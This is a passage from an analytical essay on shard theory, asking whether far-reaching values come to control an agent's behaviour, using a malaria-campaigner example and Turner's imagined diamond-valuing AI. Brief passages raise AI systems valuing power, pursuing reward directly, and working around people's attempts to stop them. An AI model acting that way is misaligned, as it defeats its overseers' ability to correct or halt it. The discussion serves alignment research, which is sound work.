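Choosing between these columns would require a theory of how bids work, which shard theory lacks. In a December 2022 summary and critique, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan complained that shard theory makes no specific claims about what form bids take, how much weight each shard has or how the planner combines bids into an action. He added that it doesn't define a shard precisely or give a procedure for finding the shards in an agent. He recommended developing a formal version, even a toy one, and running experiments on small networks.

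Another reader complained that the account begins with rules like "if a diamond is nearby, go to it" and ends with shards that negotiate with each other like rational agents, without explaining what happens in between. Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap. A different reader pointed out that nothing he had read so far ruled out treating shards as small agents that become active in certain contexts and have their own utility functions. If shards were like that, an active one would respond to how good an outcome was, and the claim that stakes don't count would be false.

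The missing weights are a serious problem for the conclusion that near values settle most decisions. Suppose a near value is active in nine situations out of ten and a far-reaching value in three out of ten. We can't tell which usually prevails when both are active, because the far-reaching value might have little influence or might override everything else. The conclusion that far-reaching values come to dominate has the same problem.

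Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, had a different criticism of the theory. He thought that most of its claims were at least approximately true, but that almost none of the true ones were original. Earlier writers had described them, mainly in work on predictive processing, which treats the brain as constantly predicting its own input, and on models of the mind as many interacting agents. One reader of Chan's summary, for instance, had already written essays in which parts of the mind send competing bids to a mechanism that selects a winner. Kulveit thought the new claims were usually somewhat confused, citing the idea that genes cannot reach human values and what he called naive intuitions about reinforcement learning.

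Lack of originality doesn't weaken the objection. If anything, it helps that people working on other problems had already arrived at the idea that the mind has parts that compete and are often inactive. His complaint about reinforcement learning is more damaging, because the objection relies on the simple picture that past rewards fix when a value will be active. Anyone who shares his doubts should be more confident that values are sometimes inactive than that we can predict which ones will be, and when.

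That is enough to support a more modest conclusion, that wide target scope does not guarantee control. This conclusion requires only a far-reaching value that is sometimes inactive when it would have made a difference, without any weights or theory of how rewards shape triggers. The person who cares about future generations only while reading about them has such a value. Better planning would help them do more for those generations while they are reading, but it would change the rest of their week only if something reminded them of the book.

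## The reply that long-range plans keep themselves active

Someone who cares about future generations only while reading about them could leave the book on the kitchen table as a reminder. People with distant aims often arrange such reminders, and a plan can serve as one too. On this reply to the objection, an inactive value still doesn't influence behaviour, but an agent's plans can activate its values, as its surroundings can, because plans are part of its mental context.

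A plan is self-sustaining if carrying it out keeps its goal represented, so that the goal keeps triggering the value behind it. Suppose the malaria campaigner decides to get mosquito nets to every household in one district within two years. She has to raise the money, count the households, choose a supplier, get the nets through customs and train people to hand them out. On most mornings during that time, she will also be cold, late and close to coffee.

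### How thinking of a goal prolongs itself

The project starts when she reads a report on child deaths in the district, which triggers her concern about malaria and makes her think of nets. That thought becomes part of her mental context and triggers the concern again, which pushes her planner to keep thinking about nets instead of lunch. Her next thought, about how many households there are, also involves the district and the nets, so it has the same effect. The process will continue even if she puts the report away.

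Shard theory already contains what this loop needs, since rewards shape thoughts too, and Turner points out that people decide what to think about next, just as they decide what to do. One defender of the theory goes further and claims that planning is just this loop, with no separate planner. On this view, an agent's learned computations respond to the current thought, and their response becomes the next thought, much as a language model adds each word it produces to its own input.

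Near values also produce loops, as when someone tries not to think about a doughnut and keeps thinking about it. But the campaigner mostly stops thinking about coffee once she has drunk it, while nothing she does this morning will eradicate malaria. So a distant target has an advantage that the objection overlooks: the agent doesn't reach it and move on. The loop may not lead to much useful work, though. A concern about malaria may bring up whichever thoughts activate it most, and a picture of children asleep under nets could do that better than a customs form.

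The loop is also easy to interrupt. If an average spell of thinking about the project lasts for a time $L$, and an average gap before something starts another spell lasts for $W$, then the project is on her mind for this share of her waking life:

$$\text{share of time active} = \frac{L}{L+W}$$

| Average gap between spells | Spells of 15 minutes | Spells of 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (one waking day) | 2% | 16% |
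| 1 hour | 20% | 75% |
| 10 minutes | 60% | 95% |

A stronger loop lengthens the spells but doesn't shorten the gaps. It can explain how she finishes a grant application in one sitting, but not how the project lasts two years, because she will sleep about 730 times in between, and each morning something other than the loop has to bring the project back to mind.

### Goals kept in memory and in writing

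Working memory, the brain's short-term store, covers the shortest gaps. The campaigner answers the phone, hangs up and goes back to counting households, because the count was still in her mind. Recurrent neural networks have something similar. At each step, such a network computes a new internal state $h_t$ from its latest input $x_t$ and its previous state:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

If the previous state contains information about a goal, the goal can affect what the network does now, even when nothing in the latest input relates to the goal. The goal lasts as long as $f$ preserves that information.

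Language-model agents can also store a goal as text. Suppose the campaigner gives an agent three weeks to find a supplier. The agent first writes that it needs the lowest price for 60,000 nets that meet the safety standard and can arrive by March. At each later step, its input is its transcript, which contains its instructions, its reasoning and the results of its actions. If that sentence is still in the transcript at step 400, the agent reads it again, word for word. For longer jobs, it can save the plan in a file and open it later. Each reading can trigger whatever learned computations respond to such goals, and these affect what the agent does and writes next.

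This gives shard theory a new kind of agent to explain. *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opens by suggesting that it is time to re-evaluate the theory, because chains of thought give researchers a much better, though imperfect, view of how models reason. They also let researchers test whether a particular thought is a trigger, more cleanly than anyone can with a person. Researchers could delete the sentence about the nets at step 200, leave everything else in place, and see whether the agent's choices change. If they don't, something else is keeping the agent on course, such as the original instruction or a habit from training.

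Participants in the discussion disagreed more about future models than about current ones. The contributor who thought the theory fitted current models took its main lessons to be that language models are not maximisers and do not treat reward as their target, but expected both to change by default in later systems. The person who had asked the question used to object that a more agentic shard, or a group of them, would eventually take control, but then found that claim in Chan's list of the theory's theses. This left it unclear whether shard theory describes a mature agent or only a stage on the way to one. A shard might take control through written plans, for example, because a value that is active when the agent writes a plan can affect every later step at which the agent reads that plan.

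A goal can be stored without being active, however. A sentence 100,000 words back in a transcript may barely affect the agent's next step, and a file has no effect until something prompts the agent to open it. Storing a distant goal therefore keeps the agent from losing it between steps only if the agent rereads the goal and the words still trigger the value.

### Leaving the next step to a cue

The campaigner can also arrange for her surroundings to prompt her. While she is thinking about the project, she links each subgoal to a situation that will come up. She plans to ring the district office for the household figures when it opens on Monday, send the figures to the supplier when they arrive, and fill in the budget when the supplier sends a quote. On Monday she sees the entry in her calendar and rings without having to think about malaria, and the figures she gets from the call prompt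 the next step.

This mechanism works even if most of the objection is true. The objection holds that near, concrete situations trigger values best, and the campaigner uses such situations. The bid that gets her to pick up the phone may come from a near value, such as a dislike of overdue tasks or a wish not to keep an official waiting. Her concern about malaria has to be active when she sets up the sequence, but not at every step.

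The weakness is that one missed cue can stop everything after it. If the project has $n$ steps and she responds to each cue with probability $p$, she completes the whole sequence with probability $p^n$. With fifty steps and a 95% success rate at each, that is about 8%. If she also reviews the project every week and catches nine out of ten missed cues in time, the failure rate at each step falls from 5% to 0.5%, and the chance of completing all fifty rises to about 78%. The review also reminds her of the goal, so she can deal with problems she had set no cue for.

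Cues can thus keep a distant aim active through a long series of immediate situations, provided the agent foresaw them. They help much less with decisions the agent didn't plan for. The campaigner could make a rule about coffee, but she can't make one for every small choice that uses up her time or money.

### Intentions that keep options from being weighed

So far, rival values have been able to compete for control whenever something triggers them. The philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory limits what they can compete over. In this theory, an intention settles a question for the time being, while a desire is only one of the things to weigh in settling it. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for an artificial agent. They started from the fact that thinking takes time, and that the world may change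 while an agent is still working out what to do. An agent that kept reconsidering all its plans would get little benefit from having made them.

Suppose the campaigner intends to be in the district in March to oversee the distribution of nets. She now thinks about how to get there, assumes that she will be there when she makes other plans, and doesn't seriously consider anything that would prevent it. In the 1988 design, this works as follows:

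1. New options arise when the agent works out how to carry out its existing plans, or when it notices a change in its surroundings.
2. A filter checks whether each option is compatible with those plans.
3. If an option is compatible, the agent weighs it against any competing ones.
4. If it is incompatible, the agent ignores it, unless it meets one of the conditions in a "filter override". In that case the agent weighs it against the intention it threatens.

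Suppose someone offers the campaigner a well-paid job abroad, starting in February. Under Lang's rule for combining bids, if her active values favour the job by 3 and her concern about malaria is inactive that day, she accepts about 95% of the time. With the filter in place and no override, she never accepts, because the filter removes the job from the options her values can bid for. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) points out that a filter based purely on value could not do this, since the agent might value the excluded option highly. The filter has to check whether options are consistent with earlier commitments.

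This protects the project even while the value behind it is inactive, which answers a part of the objection that the other mechanisms don't address. A plan also gives the person occasions to think about it. Bratman says in *Rational Planning Agency* that partial plans pose problems of means. Once the campaigner intends to be in the district in March, she has to work out how to travel there, and this problem becomes more pressing as March approaches.

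But this protection doesn't extend to most small decisions. Buying a coffee or spending an evening watching television is compatible with being in the district in March. Bratman and colleagues also want plans to leave many details open, because an agent can't foresee what will happen. Such a plan excludes rival projects but leaves most everyday indulgences to the usual contest of bids.

The override also depends on triggers. Bratman and colleagues say that it must be sensitive enough to catch important changes, but not so sensitive that the agent reconsiders constantly. They don't specify what conditions should trigger it. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes that an agent should reconsider when an incompatible option is valuable enough on some dimension that the agent can assess with almost no effort. In one of the paper's examples, you have already bought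 train tickets to New York to see a musical when one of your favourite artists announces a show near Washington. You know without any calculation how much you like the artist, and that could be enough to make you reconsider, though you may still decide to go to New York.

If the campaigner followed this rule, she would probably reopen her plans more often for near values than for far-reaching ones. She can see at once that the job abroad pays well, but working out how taking it would affect malaria might take her a week. An agent that could estimate distant effects quickly and reliably would not have this bias.

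Better planning could also make the filter less useful, since its purpose is to save an agent from thinking everything through. Cariani quotes earlier researchers who noted that a separate filter may be redundant when deliberation is extremely simple. An AI system that could reweigh all its options instantly might therefore not need commitment, and as its planning improved, its far-reaching values would lose the protection that commitment gives them. Cariani doubts that deliberation will become that simple for open-ended tasks, such as completing a half-written script.

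Bratman's theory is mainly about how a rational agent with limited time should reason, so it leaves open whether brains work this way. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that they do something similar, selecting a goal in one phase and pursuing it in another, with options effectively having different values in each. The campaigner might value an evening on the sofa highly while she is deciding what to do, and much less once she is absorbed in the budget. The paper also treats goals as present from the start instead of as reactions to the environment, which is nearly the opposite of the story about the baby and the juice.

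### Ruthenis on goals worked out from shards

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, makes the stronger claim that an agent can work out what its shards are for and pursue that directly, without waiting for them to bid. *Value Formation* sets out a toy model of how this might happen. The agent starts with many simple heuristics, which correspond to shards, and each recommends certain actions in certain situations. Training then gives the agent a general-purpose search procedure that can look for a plan to achieve any goal.

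The search procedure has no direct access to how the heuristics work, so the agent has to study them from the outside. It notices when each heuristic becomes active, imagines how that heuristic would respond in other situations, and infers what it tends to bring about. The agent adds these inferred goals to its world model and starts planning to achieve them. Ruthenis expects the agent then to merge them into fewer, more abstract goals, a process that *Value Formation* calls value compilation.

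In an exchange with defenders of shard theory, Ruthenis gave the example of a child who has learned to work hard at school, but whose good habits all depend on the classroom. A pandemic closes the school, and the child goes to live on a tropical island with a grandmother who bakes cakes and never disciplines anyone. Ruthenis thinks the child can still get things done before new rewards have built new habits. The child can adopt working hard as an explicit goal, think about what on the island will be distracting, and make rules on the first day to deal with it.

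This is a gap in the simplest version of shard theory, because people sometimes pursue an old aim in a setting where they have no habits to support it. Ruthenis agrees, though, that shards control most people most of the time. In the intermediate stage of the model, heuristics can also interfere with planning. Pain can take up all of an agent's attention, fear can steer its thoughts away from certain plans, and a sudden threat can make it jump back before it has finished thinking. In the model, these influences weaken as the agent develops, partly because an agent with conflicting aims works against itself. Defenders of shard theory doubt that this would push agents all the way to a single goal.

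### What adopts the goal and keeps it in mind

Their main answer is that explicit goals always depend on triggers. Something in the child has to adopt the goal of working hard, and something has to keep it in mind when the cake comes out of the oven. One defender argued that whatever does this must itself consist of learned computations that respond to the child's mental context. If so, the child on the island is still acting on shards.

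Ruthenis had also imagined someone who agrees to sleep in a haunted house to win a bet and doesn't think about spiders until one lands on their nose. If "avoid spiders" had been an explicit goal, this person would have checked the plan for spiders and turned down the bet. The defender accepted that people can learn to make such checks, but pointed out that a check only establishes whether there will be spiders. Unless something in you then bids against the plan, you will go even though you know the house is full of them.

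Ruthenis replied with another writer's example, in which someone who feels sick orders a cake for next week, knowing they will enjoy it then even though the thought of cake is unpleasant now. Ruthenis took this to show that people can act on a forecast of what their shards will want without those shards being active. But Ruthenis allowed that some higher-level shard might be bidding based on the forecast, and was unsure how that would arise.

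That concession makes the dispute much smaller. Explicit goals may need a trigger, but the trigger could be as common as deliberation. Someone who asks "does this serve what I decided I wanted?" whenever they stop to think would bring their distant goals into nearly every considered choice. They would still buy coffee on the way to work out of habit. So Ruthenis's mechanism, if it works, answers most of the objection for deliberate decisions but very little of it for habitual ones. The balance could be quite different in a language-model agent that writes out its reasoning before each action, though such an agent can reason at length about a step without considering its larger goal.

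A strong enough cue can also interrupt a well-established goal, though the plans most at risk are those that exist only in someone's current thoughts. If the campaigner's son develops a high fever, she may think about nothing else for two days, which ends the loop of attention and clears the household figures from her working memory. But her calendar, notes and intention to be in the district in March all remain, and she will probably pick the project up again.

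A gradual loss of interest may be more dangerous. *Beyond Deliberation* describes someone who forms an intention to pursue a certain career. She never reconsiders it and learns nothing decisive, yet some months later it no longer motivates her. The paper proposes that memory changes stored intentions. Recalled experiences alter the value attached to an intention, its emotional tone shifts, and its details fade until only the general idea remains. This can change what the filter excludes. If the campaigner's commitment to one district fades into a commitment to global health, a health job abroad may become compatible with it, even though she never decided to change her plans.

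### When the plan outlasts the value

Suppose instead that the campaigner stops caring about malaria altogether in the second year. The nets still arrive, because she has signed contracts, her staff expect instructions, and her calendar is full of reminders. In that year she may act no differently from someone in the same position who never cared about malaria, even though an observer would think a far-reaching value had controlled her behaviour for two years. The plan now controls her behaviour, although the value did when she began.

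The difference would show if the plan stopped serving its purpose. If a cheap and effective vaccine made the nets a poor use of the money, someone who still cared about malaria would want to switch, while someone who was only following the plan would go on handing out nets.

*Value Formation* describes another way for a goal to outlast the values behind it. Once an agent has merged several goals into a more abstract one, it stops caring about the originals. In one example, a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows concludes that what he really valued was high status, and will now happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. In people, Ruthenis suggests, a new shard grows around the abstract goal and takes the rewards that would have kept the old shards strong.

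A language model whose weights stay fixed while it works can't develop a new shard in this way. Any goal it works out during the task exists only in its temporary state or in its text. If someone deletes the text, the goal may disappear and leave the original heuristics unchanged. The goal can also persist when the heuristics change. If the campaigner replaced her purchasing agent with a model trained quite differently and gave it the same notes, it might carry on looking for the same 60,000 nets.

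These cases weaken the argument that far-reaching values control behaviour through self-sustaining plans, because a plan may persist without the value that led to it. They are less reassuring for someone worried about what an AI system will do, since a harmful plan can cause the same damage whether or not that value is still active. How long a plan must last before it matters depends on how one measures control.

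## Whether to count decisions or to weigh them

During her two-year project, the malaria campaigner buys about 500 coffees but decides to take on the project only once. If control means settling decisions, her liking for coffee has far more of it than her concern about malaria. Her concern about malaria has more control if control means changing what happens, because without it a whole district would go without nets, whereas without her liking for coffee she would have about £1,500 more and some slower mornings.

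The objection that values must be triggered is most persuasive when we count decisions, and the case for far-reaching values when we look at results. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the campaigner and still disagree about what controls her. That part of the dispute is about what "control" means, but which values determine the most important decisions is still a factual question.

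### What would change without the value

To count decisions, we find out which value settled each one and total them for each value. To weigh them, we compare how the agent would act, and what would result, with and without the value. Without her concern about malaria, the campaigner wouldn't ring the district office, fill in the budget or fly out in March. Hundreds of her actions would be different, including many that a near value settled at the time, such as a call she made because she dislikes overdue tasks.

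Testing a value's control by removing it can also give misleading answers. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the "but-for" test, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and notes that its verdicts can be counterintuitive. Suppose the campaigner goes to the café for both the coffee and the company, and either would be enough to get her there. She still goes if we remove just one of these values, so the test gives neither any control over the trip, even though she would not go if we removed both. Counting wins avoids this problem because it only compares the strength of the bids.

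### An illustration with 1,000 decisions

In a made-up example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions. A near value is active in 600 of them, always with strength 3, and a far-reaching value is active in 200, always with strength 2. Both are active in 120, and in those the stronger value determines what the agent does.

| Which values are active | Number of decisions | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Near value only | 480 | Near value |
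| Both | 120 | Near value |
| Far-reaching value only | 80 | Far-reaching value |
| Neither | 320 | Something else |

The near value wins 600 decisions and the far-reaching value wins 80. Lang's rule for combining bids would give the far-reaching value about 27% of the contested decisions, but the near value would still win 568 decisions to its 112.

Now suppose $k$ of the 80 are planning decisions, and each sets the situation for 40 later decisions, as the campaigner's decision to be in the district in March determines where she will be when she makes many other choices. The far-reaching value then wins or sets up $80 + 40k$ decisions. This total is 600 when $k = 13$, so 13 planning decisions among the 80 are enough to match 600 ordinary wins.

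This assumes that every plan lasts for all 40 later decisions. If a plan survives each later decision with probability $q$, we replace 40 with the number of decisions it can be expected to last for:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{40} q^t$$

| Chance of surviving each decision ($q$) | Decisions the plan lasts for, on average | Planning decisions needed to reach 600 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 13 |
| 99% | 32.8 | 16 |
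| 95% | 16.6 | 32 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 59 |

If $q$ is below about 87%, the far-reaching value can't reach 600 even if all 80 of its wins are planning decisions.

Setting up a decision is a weaker kind of influence than determining its outcome. The near value may still determine many of the later decisions, some of which may come after the original 1,000. The campaigner is in the district because she is concerned about malaria, but she chooses which café to work in there because she likes coffee. The same decision can count towards both totals, so the far-reaching value's total of 600 does not reduce the near value's 600.

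The illustration also favours the far-reaching value by putting every planning decision among the 80 where the near value is inactive. If the near value were active at those moments, it would win them too, and the plans would serve its target. In this example, the near value is active in 60% of all decisions and in 60% of those where the far-reaching value is active. If planning decisions followed the same pattern, the near value would win 60% of them and the far-reaching value 8%. The near value's lead would stay at 7.5 to 1 regardless of how many plans the agent made or how long they lasted.

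So the large effects of planning decisions favour a far-reaching value only if it prevails more often in those decisions than in ordinary ones and its plans last. How long a plan lasts depends on the memories, cues and commitments that sustain it. How often far-reaching values prevail in planning decisions is a separate question, and it matters only if much more depends on some decisions than on others.

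### How unequal decisions are

In trained AI systems, some decisions matter more than others. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking Policy Decisions*, conjectured that only a few of such a system's decisions are better than a simple default, such as repeating its last action. They ran trained policies many times, each time replacing the policy's choice with the default in a random set of states and recording whether the run still succeeded. They ranked states as important if the policy's own choice tended to go with success and the default with failure. They then built simplified policies that kept the original choices only in the top-ranked states.

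In simple mazes, Atari games and a task called CartPole, the simplified policies did as well as the originals or only slightly worse, often while using the default in 90% of states. But when the researchers ranked states by how often they came up, the simplified policies did badly. CartPole, where the agent has to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, shows why. The pole spends most of its time near the centre, but the agent's choices matter most when the pole is about to fall.

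The default in these experiments was to repeat the previous action, so each choice the researchers kept could carry over into the steps after it. This is a very simple version of a planning decision that shapes the next 40 decisions. The finding is good evidence that frequency is a poor guide to importance. It doesn't show which values control the important decisions, because each policy was trained for a single reward.

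The ranking also depends on the outcome that the researchers choose, such as getting more than a certain reward. The campaigner's decisions about nets rank highest if the outcome is lives saved, but her choices of flat, coat and office rank highest if it is the number of hours she spends warm and comfortable. Someone who thinks near values control most behaviour could reasonably object that measuring results in lives favours her far-reaching value from the start.

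Language models provide evidence about plans in particular. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, examined 20 chains of thought that a model wrote while solving 10 hard maths problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. The researchers sorted the sentences by type and measured each sentence's importance in two ways:

- They stopped the model just before and just after a sentence, made it answer at once, and measured how much the answers changed. Calculations had the largest effect.
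- They let the model continue 100 times with the sentence and 100 times from the point just before it, and compared the final answers in the cases where it had written something different in the sentence's place. Sentences that stated a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had larger effects than calculations.

In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In its 13th sentence, the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary. This decision made it much more likely to reach the right answer, 19. Forcing the model to answer right after that sentence would not have shown the effect, because it had not yet done any of the conversion.

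The average plan sentence had more effect on the answer than the average calculation sentence. Counting sentences would instead suggest that calculation mattered about twice as much as planning, because calculations made up about 33% of the sentences and plans about 16%. A calculation can be essential and still have little effect of its own, because an earlier plan has already made the model almost certain to do it. The same is true of the campaigner's phone calls once she has committed herself to the project. But a plan for solving a maths problem belongs to one short task and involves no conflict between values, so the result supports the general claim about plans more than any claim about far-reaching values.

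Some developers now train agents with these differences in mind. *CARL* (2025) describes a method that identifies the critical states in a language-model agent's task and credits each action taken there according to how much it raises the expected reward. The method measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible actions, since the spread tends to be more even where more depends on the choice. If shard theory is right about how rewards form values, this kind of training should mainly strengthen whatever is active at the few decisive moments. But an even spread is an imperfect sign of importance, just as a person can deliberate longer over curtains than over a five-year lease.

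### Which values are active when plans are made

Pope and Turner give a case in which planning favours a more distant aim. Someone who has just eaten may choose fruit as a snack for later, but prefer chocolate once they are hungry. On shard theory's account, their desire for chocolate is barely active after a meal, so it has little or no influence while they are planning.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, tested something very close to this. They offered free snacks to 200 employees at banks, shops and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose from apples, bananas, chocolate bars, crisps and nuts, and would get the snack a week later. Some chose just after lunch and some in the late afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers also told them whether the snack would arrive after lunch or in the late afternoon. These are the shares who chose fruit:

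| | Snack due after lunch | Snack due in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| **Chose after lunch** | 74% | 44% |
| **Chose in the late afternoon** | 56% | 22% |

People choosing a snack to eat late in the afternoon a week later were twice as likely to choose fruit if they had just eaten. Their hunger when choosing did not affect how hungry they would be when the snack came, so this is what one would expect if values have to be active to influence a plan.

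But the time of delivery also mattered. People who had just eaten were 30 percentage points less likely to choose fruit if the snack was due when they would be hungry. They weren't hungry yet, so a forecast of hunger must have affected their choice. Shard theory allows for this, since forecasts are part of the mental context. But it means that a near value can influence a plan before the need behind that value has returned. An agent with a better world model might forecast its future appetites more accurately, which would give near values more influence over its plans.

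Read and van Leeuwen attribute the effect of current hunger to the difficulty people have imagining being hungry when they are full, and full when they are hungry. That explanation fits the table about as well as shard theory does. The experiment can't show whether the wish for chocolate is inactive after lunch or whether people predict its strength badly.

There is also a reason why far-reaching values might win at planning moments even when near values are fully active. People give extra weight to whatever is immediate, and a plan usually concerns rewards that are not. Read and van Leeuwen illustrate this with a healthy option worth 25 units at first and 200 later, and an unhealthy one worth 100 at first and 100 later. Suppose a person halves the value of everything that isn't immediate:

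| | Healthy option | Unhealthy option |
|---|---|---|
| **Starts now** | 25 + 100 = 125 | 100 + 50 = 150 |
| **Starts later** | 12.5 + 100 = 112.5 | 50 + 50 = 100 |

This person takes the unhealthy option if it is available now, but chooses the healthy one if both are still some way off. The participants behaved similarly. Even those who were hungry on both occasions chose fruit more often a week ahead than on the day, although the researchers showed them the snacks both times. So a near value can be active while a person is planning and still be weak, because its reward is also some way off. In the illustration, if the near value's strength fell from 3 to 1 whenever the agent was planning, the far-reaching value would determine every planning decision in which it was active.

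Neither effect guarantees that plans will serve far-reaching values. A far-reaching value still has to be active when the person plans, and values with nearer aims may be active too. People often choose careers while they are worried about rent or hoping to impress their parents. Eating fruit next Thursday is also only a modestly distant aim. When the researchers returned with the snacks and let people choose again, most of those who had planned to eat fruit took something else. If the researchers had brought only the snack each person had chosen, the earlier choice, made after lunch, would have stood.

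### Results that nobody planned

A near value can also bring about large, distant results without any plan. The campaigner never decides to spend £44,000 on coffee, but her daily cups add up to that much. Read and van Leeuwen make a similar point about cigarettes, alcohol and rich food, which give a lot of pleasure immediately and do harm that builds up over time. Acting on a near value of this kind could end the malaria project if it led to the campaigner having a heart attack at fifty.

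If 600 choices each change some outcome by one unit in the same direction, the total change is 600 units. If the directions are random, the total will typically be about 24 units ($\sqrt{600}$). A liking for coffee always pushes spending upwards, so its effects accumulate, while the effects of a liking for variety at lunch probably mostly cancel.

A method that tests decisions one at a time will miss accumulated effects, because each coffee makes almost no difference to the campaigner's savings. *Clustered Policy Decision Ranking* (2023) builds on the work of Pouget and colleagues by grouping similar states and ranking each group by the importance of the decisions made in it. The paper argues that this is more accurate than ranking states individually. Such a method could treat all the campaigner's mornings in the coffee queue as one group, and that group could be quite important.

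Agents adjust their behaviour to bring about planned results, but not these accumulated ones. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes the outcomes that give an agent its reason for choosing a policy from other outcomes that the policy influences. The arrival of the nets is a reason for what the campaigner does, while the £44,000 spent on coffee is a side effect. If a supplier goes bankrupt, she looks for another. If her office installs a free coffee machine, she stops spending the money, and her liking for coffee gives her no reason to spend it some other way.

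Someone who wants to know what an agent will cause should therefore count planned and unplanned results alike, but should give planned ones more weight when asking which results the agent would keep bringing about if circumstances changed. This persistence is the usual worry about far-reaching values in AI systems, because a system that works around obstacles may also work around people's attempts to stop it.

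### Measuring a value's influence

Some formal methods developed for other purposes address parts of this problem. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates the routes by which one decision affects a later outcome. In its main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. The researchers estimate that the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at the tenth step.

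To find out how much of this effect would have come from later decisions, the researchers keep the original treatment at step ten but give the clinician and the AI the choices they would have made after the override. These later decisions account for 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 54.4% comes from how the different treatment would have changed the patient's condition.

The effect of the campaigner's decision to run the project could in principle be divided in the same way. Part of it comes from changes in the world, such as a signed contract that the supplier will honour regardless of what she does next. The rest comes through her own later decisions, and near values settle many of those. Dividing the effect would be more informative than giving a single total because it would show how much the project depends on her continuing to act on it. However, the method treats the clinician and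 the AI as separate agents with their own policies. Adapting it to values within one agent would require a rule for combining bids, which shard theory lacks.

Experimenters can test a written goal's influence on a language-model agent by deleting it, but deleting it once may not be enough. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often regenerate a key idea after someone has deleted it. If an agent loses the sentence about 60,000 nets at step 200 and writes it again at step 205, its later choices may not change, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the goal had no influence. The paper therefore also measures the effect of keeping an idea out of the entire chain of thought, and defines the idea's resilience as the number of deletions this takes. An agent keeps returning to a goal with high resilience, so the measure could also help to show how well plans survive.

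Another approach, which doesn't remove anything, comes from MacDermott (2024). *Measuring Goal-Directedness* defines how far a decision is directed at a goal by how well the decision can be predicted by assuming the agent is optimising for that goal. A mouse that keeps moving towards the cheese in a maze scores highly for the goal of getting cheese, while a mouse that wanders at random scores zero. Researchers could compare how well "she wants coffee" and "she wants fewer malaria deaths" predict what the campaigner does, although the result would depend on which decisions they included. The coffee goal would score higher on mornings in the queue, and the malaria goal would score higher on a year of travel and grant applications.

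Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. If there is no cheese in the maze, a mouse looking for cheese behaves no differently from one that isn't. Even when there is cheese, the mouse might want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and these goals often lead to the same movements. The campaigner presents the same problem, because caring about malaria and being determined to finish the project lead to nearly the same behaviour for two years.

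Their examples do show that a score depends on how someone describes the goal and models the situation. But to address the dispute about near and far-reaching values, researchers only need to compare two stated hypotheses over a stated set of decisions. They can do this even if the scores depend on such choices, as long as the hypotheses sometimes make different predictions, as they would for the campaigner if a cheap vaccine appeared.

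## Whether a far-reaching value can widen its own triggers and limit those of its rivals

In the illustration with 1,000 decisions, the near value was active in a fixed 600 and the far-reaching value in a fixed 200, but real agents can change how often their values are active. The malaria campaigner could walk to work along a street with no café, or take a job where she hears about malaria all day. Training can also change how often a value is active, without the agent trying to. If these processes favour values with distant targets, breadth of activation and target scope won't stay independent for long, and the objection that far-reaching values are too rarely active will weaken as an agent develops.

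Turner and Udell expect something like this to happen. Turner describes it most fully in an imagined story about training an AI system to care about diamonds.

### A value that is present at every reward

Turner chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values, and he warns that many of his details will turn out to be wrong. His AI has already learned to predict what it will observe and to move about by imitating people, so it has a concept of a diamond. Its trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. Sometimes they put out a sapphire, five chairs or a white shiny object instead, and penalise it for approaching those. This should leave it with a value about diamonds rather than shiny objects in general.

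The tasks then become harder and more varied. The AI walks to a diamond, wins simulated chess games and finds its way through real mazes, and each task ends with a diamond and a reward. Rewards in mazes strengthen whatever helps with mazes, and likewise for chess, but rewards in both strengthen the diamond value. Turner expects training to extend the value's triggers until it is active in most situations.

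The trainers also offer lotteries in which the AI can choose two diamonds for certain or a 50% chance of five. They reward it for gambling, which yields 2.5 diamonds on average, and penalise it for taking the safe option. Turner thinks this would make the AI behave more like a maximiser of diamonds, at least in similar situations. In other words, the lotteries train the AI to let the stakes affect its bids.

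By the end of the story, the AI has several values, and Turner lists when each is mainly active. These are some of them:

| What the AI values | When this is mainly active |
|---|---|
| Acquiring diamonds | In most situations |
| Being near diamonds | When it can easily bring diamonds close |
| Seeing diamonds | When diamonds are nearby |
| Gaining power | In most situations, especially when it can gain options or improve its chance of survival |
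| Playing games | When a video game is nearby |
| Human approval | Near people, in the surroundings where training began |

Acquiring diamonds has a wide target scope, since the AI could go on doing it indefinitely, and it is also active almost everywhere. Its triggers spread because the trainers put a diamond at the end of every task, not because its scope was wide. By the same reasoning, an AI whose tasks had all ended with a lollipop would think about sweets in most situations. At first the AI only wanted to reach a diamond in the same room, a target as near as the baby's pouch of juice, so in Turner's story the value becomes broad before it becomes far-reaching.

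Whenever the AI is rewarded, the reward itself is present as well as the diamonds. Chan argues that as tasks become more varied, fewer other features match reward perfectly, so training increasingly favours AI systems that pursue reward directly. Turner expects the diamond value to form first, because the AI understands diamonds long before it understands that anyone is training it. He thinks a value about reward would probably form later and stay fairly weak.

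He is also wary of arguments based on what training selects for. Wolves with sniper rifles would have more offspring than other wolves, but no series of mutations leads to a wolf with a rifle. To predict what selection will produce, one has to know which changes are available at each step, and the same caution applies to arguments that training will favour far-reaching values.

### Where a specialised value does better

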